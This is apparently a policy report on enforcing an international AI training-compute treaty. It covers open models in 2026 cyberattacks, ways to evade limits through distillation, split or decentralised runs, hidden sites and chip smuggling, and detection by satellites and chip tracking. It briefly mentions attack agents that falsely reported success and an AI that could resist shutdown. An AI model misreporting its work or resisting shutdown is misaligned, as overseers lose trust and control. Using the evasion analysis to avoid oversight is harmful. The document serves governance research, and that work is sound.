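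It is less clear how much open models contributed. ARTEX has no AI model of its own and connects to open or closed ones. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), which is not a specialist source, quotes the FBI as finding that attackers mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheaper ones. The article does not establish whether the attackers ran the models on their own chips or paid a provider, which could have cut them off. In an attack on South Korean financial institutions, the hackers used ARTEX alongside Anthropic's closed model Claude.

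Several governments blamed AI tools for attacks that autumn. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) covers incidents at Canada's foreign ministry, Britain's welfare department and the European Commission, but the statements it reports do not name a model. Investigators reportedly detected ARTEX in the Commission's case, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026).

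The attacks were fast and cheap, but not especially sophisticated. Microsoft found that ARTEX uses existing techniques, and its rapid bursts of activity are easy to see in network records. The security company Check Point found agents running large attacks for a few hundred dollars, though they still failed and sometimes falsely reported success. None of these reports estimates how many attacks would have happened without open models.

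Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive argues that the same tools can stop many more attacks. A critic replies that criminals can change tactics within a week, faster than hospitals can. The residual risk from open models is therefore the harm they add minus the harm they help prevent, and nobody has measured either well.

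### Misuse and loss of control

All this evidence concerns misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about loss of control, where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people cannot stop it. They expect loss of control to come from systems much more capable than the ones people can download.

The risk of misuse depends heavily on the level of the training limit. Epoch AI estimates that eight leading open models released between May 2025 and January 2026 each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A limit of 10^24 would have prohibited all eight, while a limit of 10^25 or 10^27 would have prohibited none. Under either higher limit, developers could keep releasing models like these, and stronger ones as their methods improved.

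Models already public would stay in use, so the remaining risk under a limit of 10^24 FLOP would depend heavily on when the treaty took effect. If public models kept trailing closed ones by four to seven months, each delay of that length would permanently give the public roughly the abilities that closed models had when the delay began.

For loss of control, small-scale use is a minor concern as long as the available models are too weak to resist a government that wants to shut them down. Kimi K3 is very unlikely to be able to do so, since it usually gets only about halfway through an undefended simulated network. Unregistered chips would become far more important if someone released or stole a model that could resist shutdown. About a million AI chips remain untraced, so inspectors would not know where to find them. If they were all H100s in clusters of sixteen, they could run 2.5 million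 agents by the estimate above.

| Risk the agreement aims to reduce | What remains under a limit of 10^24 FLOP | What remains under a limit of 10^25 FLOP or more |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Attacks with existing models, which better software could make more effective | Those attacks, plus attacks with stronger open models |
| Biological weapons | Whatever help existing models can give, which is poorly measured | The same, plus help from stronger open models |
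| Loss of control | Little, if dangerous systems need more than 10^24 FLOP | Little, if dangerous systems need more than the higher limit |

A government that mainly wants to prevent attacks like those of autumn 2026 would gain little from a threshold agreement in the short term, because the models are already public. Better defences would help sooner. Telling its citizens that the treaty protected them from such attacks would create the false confidence that makes a partial agreement more harmful.

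A government that fears losing control of AI could accept these attacks as a problem the treaty was not meant to solve. They would happen with or without the treaty, which might still prevent a much worse outcome.

The risk from biological weapons is harder to assess. A successful attack could kill millions of people, so even a small increase in its probability matters, and the trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to detect one. A government that considers this the main danger has a reason to want a low limit on training soon, before stronger models become public, but it cannot yet know how much of the danger already comes from released models and is too late to prevent.

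## How developers could stay below the limit

Developers could get a more capable model without a run above the limit in several ways, such as downloading a released model and training it further. Some would be legal. If a treaty prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP, a company that gets excellent results from 9 × 10^23 has complied, just as the designers of 138-kiloton bombs complied with the 1974 ban on tests above 150 kilotons. But a company would break the treaty if it spread a run of 10^25 FLOP over dozens of unregistered sites, however small each site was.

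Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, the parties would assume that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build a superintelligence. A developer who misjudged the length of a run could face sanctions or worse, so a cautious one would stop well below the limit.

### Clustering below earlier limits

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to cap their total cruiser tonnage only in 1930. Most earlier cruisers had been much smaller, but in the decade after the treaty all five signatories built ships at or close to 10,000 tons, which naval historians still call "treaty cruisers". Most of this building was legal, and designers had reason to fit more guns and armour into the permitted weight. Italy and Japan also built cruisers that exceeded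 the limit, some by more than a tenth.

A limit on the size of each training run would also let developers improve their methods through many smaller runs. A company with $100 million could carry out a hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP, at about a million dollars each, and keep the methods that worked best. To counter this, the MIRI draft requires inspectors to approve each run above 10^22 FLOP and check its techniques, which a treaty that limited only size would not do.

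There is little sign so far that developers deliberately keep their models below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites a 2025 Epoch AI count of more than thirty models trained at the scale of GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The eight leading open models that Epoch AI put at 4 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP are below the threshold, but a company trying to stay just under it would presumably have used more of the allowance. The cost of chips is a likelier explanation for their size. Clustering just below the threshold would be hard to detect, because many companies do not publish their training computation and outside estimates are rough.

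The EU's experience is also weak evidence of how developers would respond to a treaty, because a developer gains much more by staying just below the threshold for a ban than the threshold for a testing requirement.

### Further training of a released model

Sixteen unregistered H100s need six months to reach MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. They need only three months if they use 8-bit numbers, which they process twice as fast. Two published examples indicate what post-training at or below this scale can add to a model's capabilities.

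The example that took less computation comes from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model with 72 billion parameters that was first trained to predict text. Its developers then fine-tuned it on 14.8 billion tokens to make a chat assistant, which performed about as well as similar chat models. By the six-FLOP rule of thumb, the fine-tuning took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, little more than 1% of the original training. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in about twelve days, and under the MIRI draft nobody would have to report it.

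The other example is R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that the training took about 101,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same computing speed. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the training used 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly above MIRI's limit. The true figure may be lower, because chips are often idle for much of a reinforcement learning run. The training raised the model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

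MIRI's limit is close to the amount of post-training that turned a good model into a strong reasoner in early 2025. It would restrict more recent post-training more. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had used more than a tenth as much compute for post-training its V3.2 model as for pre-training. For a model the size of V3, that would be over 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

On sixteen chips, memory may be a tighter constraint than speed. During training, the chips have to store several numbers for each parameter, including its next adjustment. Rahman estimates that a site with the memory of sixteen H100s can run a model with a trillion parameters but can train one with only about 91 billion. R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters. Developers can reduce memory use by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones fixed.

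The draft also limits each post-training run without defining whether successive runs on the same model count together. A developer could stay below the limit by carrying out three separate runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, or one person could publish a modified model for someone else to modify again. Negotiators could address this by counting all the training a model has received since the treaty began. Inspectors could check that total at a company that keeps records, but not for a model file that has passed between strangers.

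Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a third is 3.3 × 10^24, or 33 times MIRI's post-training limit. This ratio is a reasonable way to decide who must document and test a model, but in a treaty it would allow the most additional training for the largest models. If it applied to each modifier separately, four people could each add 30% in turn and nearly triple the total computation.

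### Splitting runs, merging models and learning from a stronger one

A developer could rent computing power from several cloud companies and keep each part of a run below the size that must be reported. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to splitting a large sum into small transactions to avoid the reports that banks must file.

The banking comparison also suggests a remedy. Cloud companies already measure each customer's computing, memory and network traffic. If they verified their customers' identities and reported large jobs to a single office, its staff could look for parts of the same training run. Developers would be most tempted to split a run this way under a treaty that left cloud companies lightly supervised. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would put inspectors in nearly all of those companies' data centres.

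Merging combines the parameters of separately trained models, most simply by averaging them, and needs almost no computation. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimises parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods", which arguably excludes plain averaging. But averaging two models that started from different random values usually gives a useless result, so the method works mainly on models with a common ancestor. A single merge can combine the models' specialities, but it does not replace a much larger training run.

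Distillation is harder to deal with. A strong model (the teacher) generates examples, and a weaker model (the student) trains on them. DeepSeek tested this with a public model of 32 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, the full version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, the student scored 72.6% on the same mathematics competition. The same 32-billion-parameter model scored only 47% after large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student went through them three times, the fine-tuning took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a quarter of the MIRI draft's approval threshold.

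Whether a treaty covers distillation depends on which computation it counts. Suppose a developer takes a public model with 10 billion parameters, trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and trains it on another 100 billion tokens. All of those tokens were generated by a public teacher model with 100 billion parameters, trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The table applies MIRI's general limits to four possible totals.

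| What the treaty counts | Total FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The student's further training | 6 × 10^21 | No report needed |
| That, plus writing the text | 2.6 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| Those, plus the student's original training | 9.3 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| All of those, plus the teacher's training | 5.9 × 10^24 | Prohibited |

The MIRI draft uses the first total, because writing text is inference. Its list of approved techniques is a partial safeguard. The list covers methods of generating data, so inspectors could refuse distillation in a run above 10^22 FLOP, but they would not see smaller runs. The EU's AI Act is closer to the third total, since its preamble includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

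The strictest rule would also count the computation used to train every model that contributed to the new one, however indirectly. It would prohibit most distillation from powerful models and any fine-tuning of a model that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. The MIRI draft deliberately allows some such fine-tuning. The rule would also be difficult to apply to web text, because AI models have written much of it and nobody has recorded which ones. A treaty could exempt text that existed before a fixed date, but inspectors would still need to see the training data, and nobody would show it to them for an undeclared run.

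### Training across scattered chips

Merging becomes much more powerful when developers do it repeatedly during training. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different text for a while. The sites then exchange compressed records of how their copies have changed, average them and continue training from the shared result. They communicate so much less often than chips in an ordinary cluster that internet connections can be fast enough. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this training "distributed" when it uses several clusters and "decentralised" when a community contributes the machines.

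The table lists some of the largest public examples, with Meta's Llama 2 for comparison. The computation follows from the six-FLOP rule.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Who supplied the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with suitable hardware |
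| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Anyone, mostly with consumer chips |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | Meta's own clusters |

Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind. 0G Labs (2026), a rival company, claims in a press release to have trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025. It does not report how much text it used, so readers cannot compare how much computation the two runs took.

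Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests, and the two models were trained on different data. The result still suggests that training on scattered computers can produce a model about as good as one from an ordinary run of similar size.

These projects remain far behind the leading developers. Before Covenant-72B, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* put the gap in computation at a factor of about 1,000. Covenant-72B used about 1/140 of the 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP is the more relevant comparison for that treaty, and Covenant-72B used nearly half of that amount.

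None of these projects was trying to hide. Covenant-72B expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, equivalent to about eighteen H100s, so MIRI's original definition would have required every participant to register. Pluralis-8B is a harder case. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 contributors trained it in 40 days without any of them holding the complete model. Together, they averaged about the computing power of nineteen H100s running at 40% of peak. That was enough to exceed the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft requires approval, and there was no single site for a regulator to switch off. But a project that recruits strangers is easy to discover, and a government could act against its organisers.

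A secret network of small sites would be more dangerous, and in April 2026 MIRI reported that its definition of a cluster had left a gap that such a network could exploit. The definition relied on computing speed and on connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, but training spread across many sites can work with much slower connections. The draft already prohibited such a network, but if inspectors found a small site, its owner could deny that it belonged to a network.

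Rahman, who works at MIRI, used a simulation to estimate the cost of such a network. He kept every site below sixteen H100-equivalents and allowed up to two years for the training run.

| Size of the run | Threshold it would pass | Cost of the hardware | Efficient ordinary run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
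| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |

The largest run is only about a hundred times larger than the smallest, but its hardware costs more than two thousand times as much. The model it produces is also no better than one from an efficient ordinary run a fifth of the size. Scattered training therefore threatens a low limit much more than a high one.

The two-year assumption comes from a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

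T = 1/(h + s + i)

Here h, s and i are the yearly growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, of the computing power a dollar buys, the efficiency of training methods and spending on AI. When these grow quickly, a developer does better to wait and start a shorter run with better equipment. T is about four and a half months at recent rates, and Rahman calculates that it would be about two years under a treaty that slowed all three. A successful treaty would make slow cheating more worthwhile, though a longer run would also give inspectors and informants more time to discover it. Rahman finds that a six-month limit would reduce the quality of the models, but evasion would still be feasible.

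He extrapolated his estimates from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, and he considers the figures above 10^26 FLOP especially uncertain. Covenant-72B is a useful check at a larger size because it compressed the data sent between sites far more than his simulator had originally assumed, with little loss of quality.

MIRI's remedy was to limit each unregistered cluster to 1,280 GB of memory. Under the old definition, an unregistered site could train a larger model by using chips with a lot of memory for their speed. MIRI said the change would nearly double a cheater's costs and require five times as many sites. Rahman's full paper gives the same increase in sites but puts the added cost at roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

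The amendment does less to protect MIRI's own limit. Rahman's cheapest network for a run just over 10^24 FLOP already complies with the memory rule, so it would still cost $1.6 million. MIRI expects informants to expose a secret network because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites. But Rahman estimates several thousand sites for a run of 10^26 FLOP and only a few sites for 10^24. Informants are much less likely to expose a network that small.

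Rahman rates a register of chips that can verify their locations as highly effective against private cheats and moderately effective against states. He rates whistleblower programmes high against private cheats but low against states, and the memory rule and short-notice inspections medium against both. He recommends against monitoring internet traffic, which would reveal very little, and against slowing everyone's connections, which would be an extreme burden on the public. MIRI researchers have built a program that can recognise training from how a chip behaves, without reading its data. The program would help at registered sites but not with chips that inspectors have not found.

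Mueller, the strongest sceptic cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls AI computing "just distributed computing" and thinks governments could control it only by controlling all distributed computing. Going by Rahman's cost figures, this seems too pessimistic for a high limit, because few organisations could buy billions of dollars' worth of chips unnoticed. Mueller's view is more convincing for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, where a developer who cheats might need only a few dozen of the roughly one million chips that remain untraced.

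## How small a computing site inspectors can find

Whether anyone could keep a few dozen chips secret depends on how small a site inspectors can find. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a threshold agreement into three tasks:

- **Keeping declared chips compliant.** Inspectors monitor known sites, and can have the power cut if they are unsure what the chips are doing.
- **Bringing new chips under control.** Governments follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site, and can halt production if they lose track.
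- **Finding hidden chips.** Inspectors search for chips that already exist and that nobody has declared.

They argue that as the limit on training falls, finding hidden chips is the first enforcement task to become impossible. Governments can shut down a known data centre or factory however little computation a dangerous run needs. But a small hidden site looks like an ordinary building, and there are far more small buildings than large ones. If governments tracked every new chip, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began.

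### Looking for heat and power

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat. Removing it typically takes large chillers and an array of tall cooling towers, even though the computers fit in a building of only 2,000 square metres. This is unusual for a small building, since only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Smaller sites can use cooling equipment that attracts no attention (see the table of Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence).

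| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | Where else such cooling is common | Data centres worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | No separate estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

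The smallest of these sites fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

Koopmanschap and Barten's best evidence for what satellites can find is a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to show that the program can't find small sites, because a program that found half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

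Other researchers are more cautious. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mainly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and have no clear visual signature. Infrared images help somewhat because, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. But satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites.

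Electricity records could shorten the list, since data centres draw nearly constant power and most commercial buildings do not. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW, so a constant load of 10 MW would be weak evidence of a data centre. A load of 0.1 MW would not stand out among millions of ordinary business customers.

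*Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates methods that need little or no access to the suspected country from those that need its permission. A state can use its own satellites without asking, but it needs permission to fly over another country's territory and the cooperation of electricity companies to see their records. A violator can keep its electricity use out of those records by generating power on site.

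### Sites that somebody is trying to hide

The estimates above assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner who tries could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They caution that how much an owner could hide is very uncertain and needs more study.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examine underwater sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents. They conclude that a cheat is more likely to build underground or disguise a site as another kind of industry. One obstacle to building under water is maintenance. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

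A large hidden site would need staff constantly to handle interruptions, and any of them could inform on it. If interruptions are proportional to the number of chips, a site with 80 H100s would have one about every four weeks, which one or two trusted people could handle.

Intelligence agencies already have ways to detect underground construction, and seismic sensors might pick up vibration from fans and compressors. But the sensors have to be near the site, so inspectors could use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country. Intercepting internet traffic would reveal little, because most of the data in a training run moves between chips inside the building.

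A cheat could also hide chips at a declared data centre, where heavy power use and cooling are expected. Nuclear inspectors check the design of a plant, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centres to look for rooms that the owner left off the plans.

### From site size to training runs

A treaty limits FLOP, while satellites find buildings. To convert one into the other, suppose an H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed for a year:

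989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds = about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP

Dividing a training limit by the amount of computation one H100 can do in a year gives the number of H100s needed to reach the limit in a year. A violator would need about four times as many to finish in ninety days.

| Size of the run | H100s needed for one year | H100s needed for 90 days | Power for the one-year run | Could satellites find the one-year site? |
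|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 325 | 0.1 MW | Almost certainly not |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 3,250 | 1 MW | Probably not |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 32,500 | 10 MW | Perhaps |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 325,000 | 100 MW | Probably, unless the owner hid it well |

States could therefore check a limit of 10^27 FLOP largely by looking for computing sites. The treaties proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre prohibit runs above that level. The MIRI draft prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP, which 80 chips in ten ordinary servers could reach in a year. Inspectors would have to find those servers through chip records, informants or searches. They would have the same problem with the limit of 10^25 FLOP proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, unless the violator used more chips to finish sooner.

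Deliberate concealment weakens even the high limit, because a hidden site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP in less than ten months. If states could not rule out a site that large, they would have to rely on other evidence for this limit too.

The power figures are rough. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kilowatt per H100, but Teague and colleagues estimate 1.5 including other equipment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says a whole site typically draws about twice the power of its chips, which would be 1.4 kilowatts per H100. At 1.4 kilowatts each, a 10 MW site holds only about 7,000 H100s, so inspectors could find somewhat smaller clusters than the table implies.

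More efficient chips have the opposite effect. The same 10 MW would run about 5,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which together have the computing power of more than 11,000 H100s. Inspectors using satellites would have to find smaller and smaller sites to enforce the same limit.

### Knowing the owner without knowing the place

Inspectors could avoid much of this searching if they already knew where the chips were. Epoch AI has traced more than three-quarters of the world's frontier AI chips to their owners, but an owner may keep its chips in data centres in many countries. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips. Epoch AI could probably locate many more, since it has concentrated on the biggest sites. Even so, it expects some data centres to be too obscure to find, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

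Of the 4.5 million chips not traced to a particular company, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to others. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain untraced. That is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, although the missing chips are very unlikely to all be in one place.

A million missing chips matter more under a low limit. They would be enough for twelve sites that could each complete a 10^27 FLOP run in a year, or 12,500 sites that could each complete a 10^24 FLOP run in that time. To be sure that nobody had kept enough chips for a 10^24 FLOP run, inspectors would need a register that omitted no more than about one in 250,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips. For a 10^27 FLOP run, the register could omit one in 250.

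### What smuggling shows about chip tracking

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the best available test of whether a government can control where chips go, and the results are not encouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power.

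Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up cases reported by prosecutors and journalists, which involved nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also estimated how many chips dealers were selling inside China. The adjustment for undetected smuggling is largely a guess, with an assumed detection rate between 10% and 80%. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, for 2024 alone, had an even wider range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025).

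Trade records suggest that smuggling is substantial. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, found 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth only $13.4 million, but C4ADS counted only chips named in the trade records.

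A single order of servers can provide enough computing power to break a low training limit. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes an indictment alleging that 27 servers with H100 chips went to Malaysia and soon afterwards to China. If each server had the usual eight chips, the order contained 216 H100s, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in about four and a half months.

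Dummy equipment can also fool inspectors. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the defendants in a case involving servers worth $2.5 billion allegedly used it to pass audits. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm that the chips were genuine as well as count the machines.

A treaty might control private smuggling better than export controls do. Selling the restricted chips is legal in China, so American investigators get little help there, whereas a treaty would oblige both governments to cooperate. A treaty would help less if the Chinese or American government wanted its own secret site, because a government can leave some of the chips in its country off the register.

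Monitoring TSMC and Nvidia would also miss a growing share of China's AI chip supply. In early 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reported that the Chinese company Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China. Inspectors would therefore also need access to Chinese chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because the plants are too large and complex, but building one in secret would become easier if simpler chips were enough for a dangerous run.

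### Tracking chips after they leave the factory

Inspectors could check roughly where a chip is by measuring how quickly it answers a signal. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a trusted computer within five milliseconds, it must be within about 500 kilometres of that computer, since the signal travels both ways. This could show that a chip had not left Malaysia for China, but not which building it was in. If a chip stopped answering, inspectors would notice but would not know where to look for it.

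The chip industry's public and private statements differ on whether such tracking is practical. The American chip industry's trade association called the tracking rules in a US bill, the Chip Security Act, "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a congressman's account that Nvidia's representatives said they could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that owners could falsify their chips' locations, because current chips probably aren't secure enough against tampering.

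Nvidia announced in November 2026 that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must install its location-checking software. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers just over 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse.

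The Chip Security Act would go further by making chipmakers track advanced chips abroad and report suspected diversion. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it had not yet become law. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March would allow "periodic" audits as the only check. An owner who knew the date could move illegal chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is sound, especially for a site with only ten servers to move.

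The law's coverage is a larger weakness for a treaty. The March version applies to chips that go abroad, so it would not assure China about the chips in American data centres.

### Whether several weak methods are enough

MIRI argues that no detection method has to be sufficient by itself, and that together the methods make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep an illegal training network secret. To illustrate with invented numbers, if satellites, power records, chip records, informants and inspections each had an independent 15% chance of exposing a site, at least one would succeed 56% of the time. Satellites and power records are almost useless for finding a site with 80 chips, and at least one of the other three methods would expose it 39% of the time.

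A 39% chance of detection could deter a government that would lose three times as much from being caught as it would gain from cheating, but it would not deter one that expected a secret superintelligence to give it lasting power. The true chance may also be lower, because the detection methods are not fully independent. For example, if a cheat acquires the chips without leaving records and employs only two loyal technicians, inspectors have little reason to visit the building.

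Large sites leave more kinds of evidence. Baker and colleagues note that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records could expose a project whose chips had gone unnoticed. Construction workers, photographs on social media and satellite images might also provide evidence. MIRI's argument is therefore much stronger for a site with 80,000 chips than for one with 80.

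Chip smuggling gives some idea of how a combination of imperfect methods works in practice. If the allegations are accurate and Epoch AI's middle estimate is right, prosecutors and journalists have exposed nearly half of the smuggled computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the trade still tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because tighter controls made smuggling more rewarding.

Exposure can also come too late to stop a training run. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* dates the alleged $300 million scheme to 2023 and 2024, but prosecutors did not announce charges until October 2026. In two years, 80 H100s could complete two training runs of 10^24 FLOP each.

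## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

A site with 80 H100s is already too small for satellites to find, and anyone violating the treaty will need fewer chips each year to train a model of a given capability. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, which researchers call algorithmic progress. If the computation needed falls by a factor of three a year, a model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train today will take 3 × 10^24 in a year and 10^24 in two years. In that case, a treaty that prohibited runs above 10^24 FLOP would prevent developers from legally training that model for only two years.

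The name is slightly misleading, because much of the improvement may come from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* prefers the term "software progress" and expresses its effect as:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If methods become ten times as efficient, a run of 10^24 FLOP is worth 10^25 FLOP by the old standard.

Scher and colleagues set their limit just below the near-frontier models of August 2025, and accept that models trained at the limit will be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time a treaty takes effect. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a run at the 10^24 FLOP limit in December 2026 would produce a model about as capable as one trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025. That is roughly the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, so the intended margin below near-frontier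 models may already be gone.

### How researchers estimate the rate

The best-known estimate is that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues reached it in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by fitting a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They considered only pre-training. Epoch AI reports that with updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 64. The paper also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimate several times too high.

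Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first built a measure of capability that covers many years, because any single test soon becomes too easy. They placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale by comparing results on the tests that models had in common. They then assumed that capability depends on computation in this way:

C = k log F + b

A model's capability C can be written as C = k ln(F) + b, where F is its training computation in FLOP, k is how much capability rises with more computation, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the computation,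 since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

The estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. Two of the three Llama families imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of four or five a year, and the third implies a factor of twenty. Including the uncertainty within each family, the factor ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025 and a simpler method. For each score on an index of ten tests, it identifies the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, then measures how quickly that minimum fell. The median was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores with better data was about 60-fold.

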